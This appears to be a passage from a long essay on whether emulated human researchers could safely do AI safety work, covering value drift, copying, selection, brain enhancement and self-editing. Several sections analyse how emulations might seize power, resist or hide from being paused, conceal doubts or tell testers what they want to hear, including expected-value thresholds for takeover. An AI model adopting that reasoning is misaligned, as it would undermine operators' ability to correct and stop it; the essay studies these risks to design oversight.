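The lower rate is at least close to what psychologists report for personality. *Personality over time* (2021), a post on the psychology statistics blog Replication Index, averages some early studies and gets a one-year stability of .96, which implies roughly .65 over ten years. The blog's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) mentions another estimate of .98, and some above .99 after correction for measurement error. These are correlations across groups, though, so .98 doesn't mean that each person has kept 98% of what she cares about.

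A constant rate of change is a strong assumption, and the human data don't fit it very well. In a long-running study by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, the typical correlation between two personality tests was .77 after six years and .65 after 24. If people had kept changing at the rate implied by the first figure, the second would have been .77⁴, or about .35. One possible explanation is measurement noise, which lowers every correlation by about the same proportion however long the gap. The early drop would then be mostly error, and the real change would be slow. Another is that part of personality hardly changes at all, perhaps because of genes, so the correlation falls towards a floor above zero. Replication Index points out that even three measurements per person aren't enough to test the assumptions behind such models.

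Either explanation is reassuring for living people, but an emulation would have that same floor only if her builders had copied whatever maintains it. Drift could also speed up. An emulation who has become slightly less patient with disagreement may choose more agreeable company and so get less practice at being patient.

Like the questionnaire totals, a single likeness score does not show which motivations have changed. An emulation that scores 82% may have lost her taste for opera and her interest in chess, or she may have kept both but no longer mind misleading people.

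### Living in strange circumstances

Psychologists disagree about how much adult values depend on circumstances. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, contrast an "age stability" hypothesis, that values largely persist, with a "situational influence" hypothesis, that new events keep changing them. The second is more worrying for an emulation, because almost everything about her situation would be new. Leijen and colleagues cite three sources of adult value change that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed: social upheavals such as war, physical decline, and life events such as marriage or retirement. An emulation might escape physical decline, but she would experience events that no living person has, such as learning that the scan had killed her.

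One worry is that a crude simulated body might unsettle an emulation much as chronic illness unsettles a living person. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) found that personality becomes less stable in old age and that changes in health accounted for the decline. But people can lose the use of nearly all their muscles and adjust surprisingly well. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can usually move little more than their eyes. Of the 65 whose answers they analysed, 47 described themselves as happy. Unhappy patients may have been less likely to reply, and all of these people's brains still received signals from their hearts, guts and hormones. The survey therefore suggests that an emulation could adjust to being unable to walk, but it is little evidence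 of how she would cope without bodily sensations such as a racing heart.

Isolation might be worse. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, with delayed messages to mission control for much of the time. Mathias Basner and colleagues tracked their moods and sleep. One man reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, another developed lasting insomnia, and two showed no sign of distress. The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other. Six volunteers can't establish much, but the relationship between emulated researchers and their operators would be rather like the one between the crew and mission control, and an emulation who came to see her operators as opponents would be a poor choice to protect their interests.

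Running faster makes isolation harder to avoid. At five times human speed, an emulation would wait five subjective days for a friend's next-day reply, and in live conversation the friend would seem to speak at a fifth of normal speed. Operators could slow her down for calls, though she would get less research done, or house her with other emulations who run at the same speed. She would still live through more time than the people she loves. At five times human speed, she would live ten years while her daughter aged two. One commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expects conversations to become more boring for a fast copy, who would also have had more practice at them. At 10,000 times human speed, an hour's wait for a reply would last nearly 14 months. The essay's author accepts that running an upload that much faster than everything around it could drive it insane, but thinks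 any competent project would avoid this.

Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expected emulated minds to become less flexible with subjective age, even on hardware that never wears out. An emulated researcher who lived a very long time might keep her values but become very bad at changing her mind about anything else. We can't judge how likely this is from elderly people, because their brains have physically aged as well as learned.

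### When is a change of values corruption?

It would be strange to want an emulation's values to stay fixed for a century, since people hope to become wiser. An emulation who spends ten years thinking about how to treat other minds ought to change some of her views, but it is hard to tell such changes from damage.

A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* is fairly sure that he had different values ten years ago, and infers that the values of a copy running much faster than him would soon differ from his. The essay's author replies that we usually endorse the way our values change, so this needn't be bad. The commenter thinks that endorsement is mostly an illusion. He attributes about 70% of it to tautology, since people of course value what they now value, and 20% to a habit of justifying our decisions afterwards. Only the remaining 10% would be real consistency, meaning that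 his past self would have approved if asked in advance. The author answers that "past me endorses current me". When the commenter objects that a four-year-old would want money spent on sweets and toys, the author replies that children are still developing and that minds are much more stable after that.

The percentages are only a guess, but the commenter is right about the later self's approval. The later self will approve of nearly any change that lasts, including the ones we fear most. Someone who has joined a cult is usually glad she joined, and an emulation who no longer minds deceiving her colleagues may well regard her old scruples as naive.

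The earlier self's approval is worth more, but it is limited because people are bad at predicting how they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults how important ten values, such as success, security and pleasure, were to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the same decade of life. A similar study of personality in 7,519 people found the same pattern.

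Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that this relies on memory, and that people looking back might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection by comparing their personality results with those of 3,808 other adults, who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where a higher number means less change, the measured figure was .52, the remembered figure .51 and the predicted figure .65. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

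That comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the .52 comes from tests on two occasions, and ordinary noise in people's answers inflates the measured change. People gave their remembered and predicted answers in a single sitting. The real change may therefore have been smaller than people remembered. Quoidbach and colleagues also had no measured figure for values. Their best answer to Jarrett is probably a further study in which 7,130 people reported plain facts, such as whether they had the same best friend as ten years before. People should remember such facts fairly reliably, and they still expected fewer changes than their elders reported.

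A person who promises before the scan that she will always care about humanity is therefore making a sincere but unreliable forecast. Her objection to a later change in her emulation's values would also be an unreliable guide to whether the change was bad. Many people have given up prejudices that their younger selves would have defended, and we don't think they should have deferred to their younger selves.

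A better test is how the change came about. Before the scan, the original could say which ways of changing her mind she trusts. She might accept evidence, arguments she has discussed with people who disagree, and getting to know people unlike herself. She might rule out exhaustion, loneliness, threats and faults in the simulation. If the emulation later concludes that animals matter more than she thought, and can retrace how she got there, that looks like reflection. It looks more like damage if the change appeared during eight months without company and fades after a month among friends.

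This test will miss some corruption, because an intelligent person can find an argument for nearly anything she already wants, and isolation may have made a bad argument persuasive. Operators could ask people who haven't been isolated to judge the emulation's argument. They would also have to accept some disagreement, since an emulation who reasons well for ten years may reach conclusions that her critics haven't had time to reach. A lot of disagreement is compatible with safety work, as long as she still wants people to keep control of their future.

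### Could anyone slow the drift down?

The simplest remedy is to keep runs short. At the invented rates above, an emulation who runs for one subjective year keeps 95% to 98% of her likeness, and at five times human speed the year takes 73 days. The drawback is lost expertise. If a researcher needs three months to understand a new problem, preparation takes up a quarter of a one-year run and half of a six-month run. Somebody also has to decide what happens to her at the end, and starting again from a saved state creates other problems.

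Continued contact with the original is the remedy that follows most directly from *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, but it requires a scan that the original survives, which current methods don't allow. Even a living original would keep changing, and if the emulation ran at five times human speed, she would age only one year for every five of the emulation's. She could still help by telling the emulation what it used to care about. If the scan kills her, old friends and a long recorded interview could partly replace her. For safety work, though, regular contact with many ordinary people may do more good, because an emulation that talks only to its original could share her blind spots indefinitely.

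Operators could also repeat the tests they used to check the copy, which measured its choices and its reactions to sleep loss. A single test is too imprecise to catch slow drift. With the standard error of 3.7 percentage points from the earlier 200-question example, if agreement with the original fell by two points per subjective year, the loss would take nearly four years to reach twice that error. Frequent tests would reveal a trend sooner, as long as the questions are new each time and the emulation doesn't learn what the operators want to hear.

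The tests also need a baseline, because a living person's answers would drift too. Operators could give the same tests to a group of living researchers and check whether the emulation changed faster than almost all of them. But an emulation running at five times human speed would live ten years while the comparison group lived two. A project would have to start collecting its human data a decade or more before the first emulation runs, or run the emulation slowly enough for the comparison group to keep up.

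Finally, the original and the operators could agree on stopping rules before the scan. For example, they might agree that the emulation will be paused if two successive tests show her becoming more willing to deceive people, or if she has gone a subjective month without real company, and that outsiders will then decide whether she continues. It helps to write this down early because an emulation who has drifted may no longer see the need for it. Measured rates of change in living people would be a better starting point for the limits than the original's own estimate of how much she will change. If she underestimates this, as most of Quoidbach's participants seem to have done, ordinary growth will trigger the rule so often that the operators will learn to ignore it. The limits should be much tighter for changes in honesty than for changes in taste. The operators must also be able to pause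 her without her cooperation.

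## What do copying, selection and enhancement do to the motivations?

An emulation who runs alone at human speed does no more work than one living researcher, so her operators will want many fast copies of her, and eventually some that are smarter than the original. Copying her, speeding her up and giving her external tools all leave the brain model unchanged, but adding memory or giving her a new architecture alters it. An emulation who edits herself also chooses the changes.

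### A thousand copies of one opinion

A new copy has all the motivations of the emulation she came from, and all the same flaws. If the first emulation trusts elegant proofs too readily, so does every copy. When a thousand copies agree that a new AI is safe, the operators therefore learn much less than they would from a thousand different people. For averaged estimates, such as the probability that an AI will deceive its developers, a standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

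effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5 (an invented figure), a thousand copies are worth about two independent reviewers, and a million copies are worth hardly any more.

Even people who work separately make many of the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. Copies of one person also share a childhood and an education, so their errors are probably more alike.

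Copies would also tend to respond alike to temptation. The earlier worst-case figure, that about 15 in a thousand copies would take a chance to seize power, is only an average. If we are unsure what sort of person she is, almost none of the copies might do so, or almost all of them. Setting copies to guard one another wouldn't help much, because the guards would find the same excuses convincing.

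Copies begin to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. In a study published in 2013, Julia Freund and colleagues kept 40 genetically identical mice in one large enclosure for three months. The mice differed more and more in how much they explored, and those that roamed more also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus. The mice were young, so copies of an adult might diverge more slowly. Operators could encourage divergence by giving copies different problems and different colleagues. Agreement among the copies would then be stronger evidence for their conclusions, but operators could infer less about any copy from the original's good record or from tests of another copy.

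Copying can also cause conflict without changing anyone's motivations. One researcher's desire for credit for a discovery is fairly harmless, but a thousand copies of that researcher who each want the credit are rivals.

### Shulman's superorganisms

"Superorganisms" is Shulman's name for the self-sacrificing groups of copies that he expected competition to favour. His argument goes roughly as follows:

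1. Human productivity varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. Operators could save an emulation's state when she is at her best, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.
2. A group could also improve its members over time. It could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or try out simulated drugs and surgery on them, then build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest.
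3. Both methods delete enormous numbers of copies. Emulations who care mostly about their own survival would resist. Those who put the group first, or who regard a nearly identical copy as survival enough, would agree to it.
4. Some people already think this way. Shulman mentions a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere.
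5. Cheap copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage can then outbid the others for computers, and emulations who depend on their wages can no longer afford to run.
6. A single country could forbid all this. But Shulman expected that an emulation economy might double in size within weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that didn't. Only some form of global governance could hold the pressure back.

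The first of his two conclusions is that superorganisms increase the danger to human values. A ruler could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies of one saved state, with as many officers as residents, and none of them would waver. A superorganism might also start a war in which it expected to lose 90% of its members, because it could replace them afterwards.

The other conclusion is that superorganisms could solve coordination problems that people cannot. Two countries that distrust each other could enforce a treaty through inspection teams that include copies from both sides. The inspectors would be allowed to send only short, public messages, and the operators would return them to a saved state after each inspection so that they could not take military secrets home. Such treaties could hold back dangerous technology. Shulman advised shaping the character of the earliest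 emulations through careful selection and testing, since later groups would descend from them.

The argument depends heavily on steps 5 and 6. A single well-funded safety project working during a global pause on AI development would not face such a market, though its managers might still prefer the copies who object least.

### Hanson's clans

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are harder to maintain than Shulman assumed and achieve less. Values are more unified within a single brain than across a family or a species, and within a firm than across a nation, which suggests that keeping them aligned gets harder as a group grows. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Evolution has also long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably sacrifice something else, such as mental agility.

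Hanson thought that contracts and property rights could provide most of the gains. Before copying, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. This requires a willingness to keep agreements even when the terms are harsh, but not devotion to a group. He conceded that all the workers in one trade might be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that such workers would coordinate somewhat better, but he saw no reason to expect this to spread to a whole civilisation.

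In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a looser arrangement in which emulations form "clans", or groups of copies of the same person. Clan members may share a reputation, but they don't necessarily put the clan first. His scenario still has much in common with Shulman's forecast, since employers usually copy whole teams together and most emulations are temporary copies that end after one short task.

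Shulman and Hanson both expect huge numbers of short-lived copies, but they disagree about why a copy would accept a brief life. Shulman thinks copies in a superorganism would accept it out of loyalty, while Hanson thinks copies in a clan would accept it because they had agreed to the terms. Hanson's argument is stronger on scale, since Shulman gives little reason why loyalty should extend from one lineage to the world. But Hanson's picture isn't very reassuring for a safety project. A market that rewards emulations for accepting harsh terms also selects among human motivations, and there is no particular reason to expect it to select the ones we'd want in a researcher who guards against dangerous AI.

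### Going back to a saved state

Shulman's inspectors rely on a more general safeguard. Each copy works only briefly before operators replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved state, so no copy has time to drift far. Shulman imagined that members of a superorganism would consent to this, but it might still wrong them.

The method has an advantage for testing, because the operators can test the same state they plan to use, and no fresh copy remembers an earlier test. If they give 3,000 fresh copies one staged chance each to seize power and all of them refuse, the true rate at which copies would take such a chance is probably below 0.1%, by the same rule that gave 1.5% for 200 questions. This limit applies only to chances that resemble the staged ones, and only if the copies believe the staged chances are real.

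But research requires learning. Shulman's answer was to save a new state once the emulation has learned what a job needs, but that state also includes everything else that changed while she was learning. If a project saves a new state after every subjective month of work and always continues from the latest one, after 60 months her motivations have had five subjective years to drift. A project that never updates the state keeps her motivations but loses the expertise she would gain through work. *Shulman On Superorgs* adds that it may be impossible to merge copies who have adapted to different jobs into one mind with all their skills, so relying on a single version would slow innovation.

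Restored copies are also easier to manipulate. Someone who wants a copy to release a dangerous AI could try a thousand arguments, each on a fresh copy, and any argument that works once will probably work again. The copies would not remember the failed attempts, so the operators would have to keep records and warn each new copy.

### Selection without any change of heart

A population of emulations can change its motivations even if none of its members do. Imagine a project with many copies who have worked apart for long enough to differ. One in a hundred has become a little readier to hide doubts about her own results. This makes her look more productive, so in each round of copying the managers copy emulations like her 1.5 times as often as the rest. If her copies keep the trait, its share of the population after n rounds is:

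share = 0.01 × 1.5ⁿ / (0.01 × 1.5ⁿ + 0.99)

| Rounds of copying | Share who hide their doubts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 12 | 57% |
| 20 | 97% |

No emulation in this example has changed her mind, so tests that compare each one with her own earlier state would find nothing wrong. The managers never intended to favour concealment. Even if they copied the concealers only 1.05 times as often as the others, concealers would still become a majority after about 95 rounds, or under two years of weekly copying.

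Selection among emulations can work faster than natural selection because copying preserves what an individual has learned as well as what she was born with. If one emulation picks up a bad habit, thousands of copies could have it within days. Shulman also worried that competition could force nearly everyone to adopt deliberate software changes that raise productivity but make insanity or altered values more likely.

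Operators can watch for this selection effect by measuring how common each trait is across the whole population. They could weaken it by choosing randomly which emulations to copy from those who do acceptable work, though they would lose some output. Going back to one early state removes the effect entirely, but only if operators choose that state before seeing who performs best. Shulman's educational experiments, which build each generation from the top performers, would reintroduce it.

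### Running faster and adding tools

If operators speed up every part of a simulation equally, including the simulated body, the brain model passes through the same states in the same order, but the outside world seems slow to the emulated person. Besides making her lonely, this could change what she learns from other people.

In the three-factor learning rule described earlier, a synapse changes only if a signal such as dopamine arrives before the trace of its recent activity has faded. Suppose the trace fades to 37% of its strength each second, and a human colleague smiles one second after the emulation makes a joke. If the emulation runs at human speed, 37% of the trace is left when she sees the smile. If she runs five times faster, she sees it after five subjective seconds, when less than 1% is left. She could still learn from the smile by thinking about it, as people do with delayed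 praise. But her quick, unreflective social learning would come mainly from others running at her speed, who may all be copies of her.

Enhancing an emulation with tools that she understands is a milder intervention. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an emulation will stay aligned while writing such tools for herself, but it doesn't include large machine learning systems that nobody can explain among them.

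That distinction is useful, but it concerns only what she wants. Any tool also changes what she can do, and a slightly vindictive researcher becomes much more dangerous with a program that can break into any server. If she has an AI adviser and accepts its suggestions nine times out of ten, many of her decisions will reflect whatever aims its training gave it, however faithfully her operators copied her own.

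### Adding memory

A searchable archive is just another tool, but increasing the brain's own capacity to remember can change how an emulation feels about the past, because those feelings depend partly on forgetting. In 2006 Elizabeth Parker and colleagues described a woman who could recall almost every day of her life since her teens and found the constant stream of memories exhausting. An emulation with a memory like that might find it very hard to forgive an operator who had once lied to it, though a single case can't show how likely this is.

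Experiments on mice provide more direct evidence of side effects. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues reported that mice with extra copies of one receptor gene, active mainly in the forebrain, learned faster and remembered longer than ordinary mice. Two years later, Feng Wei and colleagues found that these mice also reacted more strongly to lasting pain. The receptor contributes to memory, but brains also use it for other things.

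### Yudkowsky's case against upgrading brains

Yudkowsky (2008) made the best-known argument against changing an emulation's architecture. Brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, and each part works only within narrow limits that suit the other parts. To upgrade an emulation, engineers would need to know in detail how the brain's high-level functions contribute to intelligence, and by then they would probably know enough to build an AI instead. He compared upgrading an emulation to inflating a bird to the size of a 747 instead of building the aeroplane. He also thought that anyone who was insane and substantially smarter than human would be a catastrophic risk.

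In 2009 Yudkowsky added the example of Williams syndrome, a condition in which a stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. Children with it are extremely sociable and unusually unafraid of strangers. They talk relatively well but struggle with simple problems about shapes. He drew on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who suggested that these children's frontal lobes are close to normal size while regions further back are smaller, so signals from the front have more influence than they should. If that is right, engineers who enlarged one healthy region of an emulation's brain could change her character just by upsetting the balance between regions.

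He also expected the danger to grow with each upgrade. Even if the first upgrade works, the next one starts from a brain already further from the conditions it evolved for. Some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, and the emulation might not notice if her goals shifted only slightly each time.

Williams syndrome is weaker evidence than it looks, because the missing stretch contains more than two dozen genes, some of which may affect sociability directly rather than by changing the relative sizes of brain regions. But the general warning doesn't depend on this example, since much smaller chemical changes alter people's personalities. The 2026 essay that compared faulty update rules to chronic drug use also predicts that the effects of a large upgrade will be harder to interpret in a brain than in an AI whose developers control its design.

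The size of a change to the brain doesn't reliably show how much it will affect someone's motivations. An antidepressant is a small chemical intervention, but it reaches circuits all over the brain, including those for emotion. Adding millions of neurons to one visual area would be a much bigger change, yet it might affect the person's motivations less.

People also often reply to Yudkowsky by asking why evolution hasn't already made the improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The wisdom of nature* (2008), suggested that this question can have good answers: the trade-offs may have changed since our ancestors' time, what evolution selects for may differ from what we want, or evolution may have had no way to produce the improvement. All three apply to an emulation, because she doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or find enough to eat. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification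 methods*, tsvibt lists similar ways to get around what he calls Algernon's law, the principle that any easy change evolution left out probably has a drawback.

These replies show that a brain could be more intelligent, but not that its owner would still want the same things. tsvibt expects much more value drift from emulation than from the other methods he compares. One reason is that structures beneath the cortex, which matter especially for values, are more varied in their physiology and would take more scientific work to model. A project aimed mainly at intelligence could have a capable cortex long before it got those structures right.

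### Can an upgrade leave the motivations alone?

The obvious way to enhance an emulation is to improve only the parts of the brain that reason. In Byrnes's terms, engineers would enlarge or refine the cortex and leave the steering circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem unchanged.

Ordinary human variation gives this plan some support. In 2022 Jeromy Anglim and colleagues pooled data from more than 160,000 people and found that intelligence correlated at only about .2 with openness to experience, and more weakly with the other four main personality traits. Very clever people seem to have much the same range of temperaments as everyone else. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that modestly enhanced researchers would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us, and would not need to stay sane while growing into minds millions of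 times larger.

But the parts of a clever person's brain all grew together, adjusting to one another for twenty years. We can't infer from such people what would happen if engineers enlarged half of a finished brain.

A more basic difficulty with the plan is that a person's learned values sit largely in the cortex, the same tissue the engineers want to change. Even if they left the steering circuits untouched, those circuits would receive different signals. For example, a cortex that predicted the world more accurately would leave fewer of the pleasant surprises that dopamine neurons respond to, so work that used to excite the emulation might bore her.

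Parkinson's disease again provides a human example. Surgeons sometimes treat its movement symptoms with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. In 2007 Michael Frank and colleagues reported that patients no longer slowed down for difficult choices when the stimulation was on. The surgeons aimed to improve movement but also affected caution, which matters a great deal in a safety researcher. By contrast, cochlear implants supply the brain with sound from outside, and nobody seriously worries that they change what their users value. Enhancing ability without changing motivation therefore looks realistic for new senses and outside tools, but doubtful for changes deep in the brain.

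Emulation offers an unusually good way to test how an alteration affects motivations. Operators can alter one copy, leave another unaltered, and give both the same experiences. The unaltered copy shows how the emulation would have turned out without the change, a comparison that is impossible for a living person. Operators would need several copies of each kind, since copies also diverge by chance. The copies' experiences will also soon differ if the enhanced copy loses interest in the unaltered copy's friends and books.

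Trying many upgrades and keeping those that pass tests is also a form of selection. Suppose a project tests 1,000 alterations, each on a separate copy. All of them raise ability, but 900 damage the motivations. The tests catch 95% of the damaged copies and pass all the sound ones. The project then keeps 100 sound copies and 45 damaged ones, so nearly a third of the copies that passed are damaged, in the ways that are hardest to detect.

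### When the emulation edits herself

An emulation with access to her own model might begin with changes that most people would sympathise with, such as removing her boredom during a long proof and later the grief that keeps interrupting her work. Guilt about a missed deadline may then seem like one more distraction. Edits like these could give her new values in an afternoon. After each one, the edited mind judges the result, and people tend to approve of whatever values they have ended up with.

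*Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that even well-intentioned emulations will need some answer to the "tiling problem", the question of how an agent can be confident that a more capable successor will keep its goals. If the world has paused more dangerous kinds of AI, emulated researchers could run fast and work on the problem before enhancing themselves. Without a pause, they would have to learn how to improve themselves safely while racing against AIs that are easier to improve. The essay describes this as very hard, though the emulations would at least start out aligned.

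A partial safeguard is to not let the latest version of the emulation decide whether to make the next edit. Operators could require approval for each edit from unedited copies of the emulation and from people who are not her copies, and have them compare the result with the unedited emulation instead of the previous version. This would stop a long series of small changes from being approved because each looked trivial. It would work best for the early edits, while the unedited copies can still follow the reasoning. By the twentieth edit, they might have to trust the enhanced version's judgment, so the safest rule would be to stop editing before then.

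## Are human motivations safe enough for this work?

If an emulation is copied perfectly, is never edited, and keeps wanting exactly what the original person wanted, she is as safe as the original would be in her position. But that position might involve having a thousand copies of herself, all thinking several times faster than the people in charge of them, which no human has ever experienced.

### The case for trusting a perfect copy

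Eth (2017) makes the most detailed optimistic case, in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Eth argues that anyone who builds an AI from scratch has two hard problems: how to give it whatever values they choose, and how to specify values such as fairness in terms it can use. An emulation would already have compassion and other human values, at least if the original person had them. Psychologists and psychiatrists also have long practice at spotting antisocial tendencies in people, and could look for them in an emulation.

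Eth expects a bad emulation to do less damage than a bad AI. When he wrote, the world already had seven billion minds of human ability, and none had taken it over. Brains are also messy, so an emulation would probably improve herself slowly enough for people to stop her.

Yudkowsky and Soares relied on similar reasoning when they called humans "pre-aligned", though by then they were writing about living people. Byrnes argues more generally in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if humans can act in ways that eventually lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like agents probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. He is writing about AI with human-like social drives, not emulations, and he adds that the agents would need good prosocial motivations.

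Byrnes's argument is attractive, but it moves rather quickly from claims about humanity to claims about individual agents. Whatever good humans have achieved so far came from large numbers of people who could argue with one another, vote one another out and call the police. It doesn't follow that any one of them would have done as well alone and unopposed.

### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith begins with the usual argument for expecting AIs to seek power. Nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference, so an agent with such a goal has some reason to seek them and, in the extreme case, to take control from everyone else. The argument also applies to familiar human goals. Someone who wants to cure Alzheimer's disease or end factory farming could do it more easily if nobody could stop them.

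Good values don't remove the incentive to take over. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that the argument applies about equally well to an AI with perfect long-term values, which would still take over and then do good things with the world. This is a particular problem for safety work, because an emulated safety researcher may sincerely believe that a reckless company is about to get everyone killed. The more she cares about humanity, the stronger her reason to seize the means to stop it.

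Carlsmith also thinks we feel fairly safe around other people largely because our civilisation limits what any individual can do. Police, rivals, elections and the need to sleep mean that hardly anyone gets a realistic chance to take over, so we don't have a long record of people turning such chances down. Eth's seven billion people are therefore weak evidence of good character.

Some historical cases are encouraging. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783, a year after one of his officers suggested that he become king. But he might well have failed if he had tried to rule, and people still admire him for resigning partly because so few victorious generals do. The discouraging cases are also hard to interpret. *3. Uploading*, an essay from a series on AI and ethics, argues that only a tiny fraction of autocrats have served their citizens' interests well, but acknowledges that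 autocrats may be a biased sample. Most of them fought hard to get power. We know very little about what a conscientious researcher would do with power she never sought.

Carlsmith concludes that we shouldn't assume emulations are safe if they would have the kind of opportunities to take over that people expect advanced AIs to have. A single emulation running at human speed on a computer with no network connection has no such opportunity, so Eth's relative calm about the first emulation seems reasonable. That reasoning doesn't apply to a large population of fast emulations that runs important parts of the economy.

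### When would a takeover pay?

Most people would get more of what they want if they ruled the world, but having a reason to want power is very different from trying to seize it. Carlsmith's February 2025 essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking offers a way to think about the difference, by comparing an agent's best "rogue" option with her best non-rogue option. In this framework, her choice depends on how content she is with the non-rogue option, how much she wants the power, how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it, and how much she fears the consequences of failing.

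With invented numbers, suppose that complying is worth 60 to an emulation, a successful takeover is worth 100 and a failed one is worth 0. If C, S and F are those three values and p is the chance of success, the takeover pays when:

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C, or p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Here that means a chance above 60%. Now suppose she has a conscience, and guilt over having seized power would reduce the value of success by 30, to 70. The threshold then rises to 60/70, or about 86%.

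| Situation | Threshold without a conscience | Threshold with one |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 60% | 86% |
| Failure is much worse (−100) | 80% | 94% |
| She is more content to comply (80) | 80% | She never tries |
| She expects a disaster if she complies (20) | 20% | 29% |

If her real chance of success is 5%, she complies in every row of the table, with or without a conscience. Nearly everyone alive is in roughly this situation, which explains why societies can function even with some fairly unscrupulous people in them. Twenty years of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a conscience than we'd like. Someone without one might have behaved just as well because she never had a good enough chance to do anything else.

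At the other extreme, suppose a takeover is certain to succeed. If her conscience lowers the value of success by 30, success is still worth 70 to her, more than the 60 she gets otherwise, so she takes over. Her conscience would have to lower the value by more than 40 to stop her. When operators no longer limit her options, whether she takes over depends on her character, which they have never seen tested in this situation.

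An agent with many routes to power can also look for one that troubles her less. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. A researcher who would never lie or kill might still accept emergency powers from a frightened government and then find reasons to keep them. If guilt over that route lowers her utility by only 10, the threshold falls from 86% to 67%.

The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for a safety project. The emulation there thinks that things will go very badly if she does as she's told, though she is no greedier than the one in the first row. A safety project might actively look for that belief when it hires.

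People don't usually make decisions this way. Many of us rule out certain acts without estimating the odds. In his later essay on human-like motivations, Carlsmith argues that AI safety should mostly rely on this kind of refusal. An honest person won't lie now even if telling the truth means she will have to lie five times later, because she is refusing to lie rather than trying to minimise the number of lies.

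He also thinks refusals of this kind tolerate small errors fairly well. Two honest people may disagree about whether some contrived half-truth counts as a lie, yet both will be honest in nearly all real situations. Letting either of them reshape the entire future to suit her ideals is much riskier, since small differences could matter enormously there. This is good news for emulation, because plenty of people have firm inhibitions of this sort. It is also good news for AI, because Carlsmith argues that safe motivations needn't be especially human-like, by which he means built from human concepts, not similar to what people actually want. They have to produce refusals in the dangerous situations that really come up.

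### Would she let anyone stop her?

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith listed three common meanings of "corrigible" AI: an AI that is useful and safe without being fit to rule the universe, an AI that lets people correct it and shut it down, and an AI that obeys like a butler. Most people are reasonably safe to be around. But they resist being killed or brainwashed, the nearest human equivalents of being shut down or retrained, and few would agree to obey someone like a butler forever.

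An emulation may be easier to stop than that comparison suggests. Pausing her is closer to a general anaesthetic than to death, and millions of people accept anaesthetics every year because they trust the hospital to wake them up. If operators had always restarted her when they promised to, she might not mind being paused much. She would have far more reason to resist if they planned to delete her, or to edit out the loyalties that made her object. Whether she resisted would therefore depend largely on how far she trusted her operators, and a human-like agent could lose that trust for good reasons.

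She might also resist for the sake of the work. Suppose she is two weeks from finding a flaw in a rival's AI, and the operators want to pause her for a month. A dedicated researcher could easily persuade herself that hiding a copy of herself was responsible.

Carlsmith suggests in the same talk that a conscientious objector might be a better model than a butler. Such an agent refuses an order it finds abhorrent, but doesn't sabotage attempts to retrain it or shut it down. Civil servants do something similar when they resign over a policy and don't obstruct their successors. Some people have met this standard, and most of us wouldn't want complete obedience from a person anyway. But it demands more of an emulation than of a civil servant, because the emulation may have to accept having its mind altered or being shut down.

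### What power does to people

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing prison guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is poor evidence that power corrupts. Thibault Le Texier went through its archives and reported in 2019 that the experimenters had coached the guards.

Later psychologists often asked volunteers to recall a time when they had power over someone, then compared them with people who had recalled being powerless. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to recall one or the other and then draw an E on their own foreheads. About 33% of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone looking at them, against 12% of the others. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another point of view. Many Labs 3, a large collaboration, repeated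 the study with thousands of participants and found an effect close to zero.

"Power posing" also replicated poorly. In 2010 Dana Carney and colleagues had 42 people hold either expansive or cramped postures for two minutes. They reported that 86% of the expansive group then accepted a gamble, compared with 60% of the cramped group, and that the postures also changed hormone levels. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015. The expansive group said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and willingness to take risks hardly differed from those of the cramped group.

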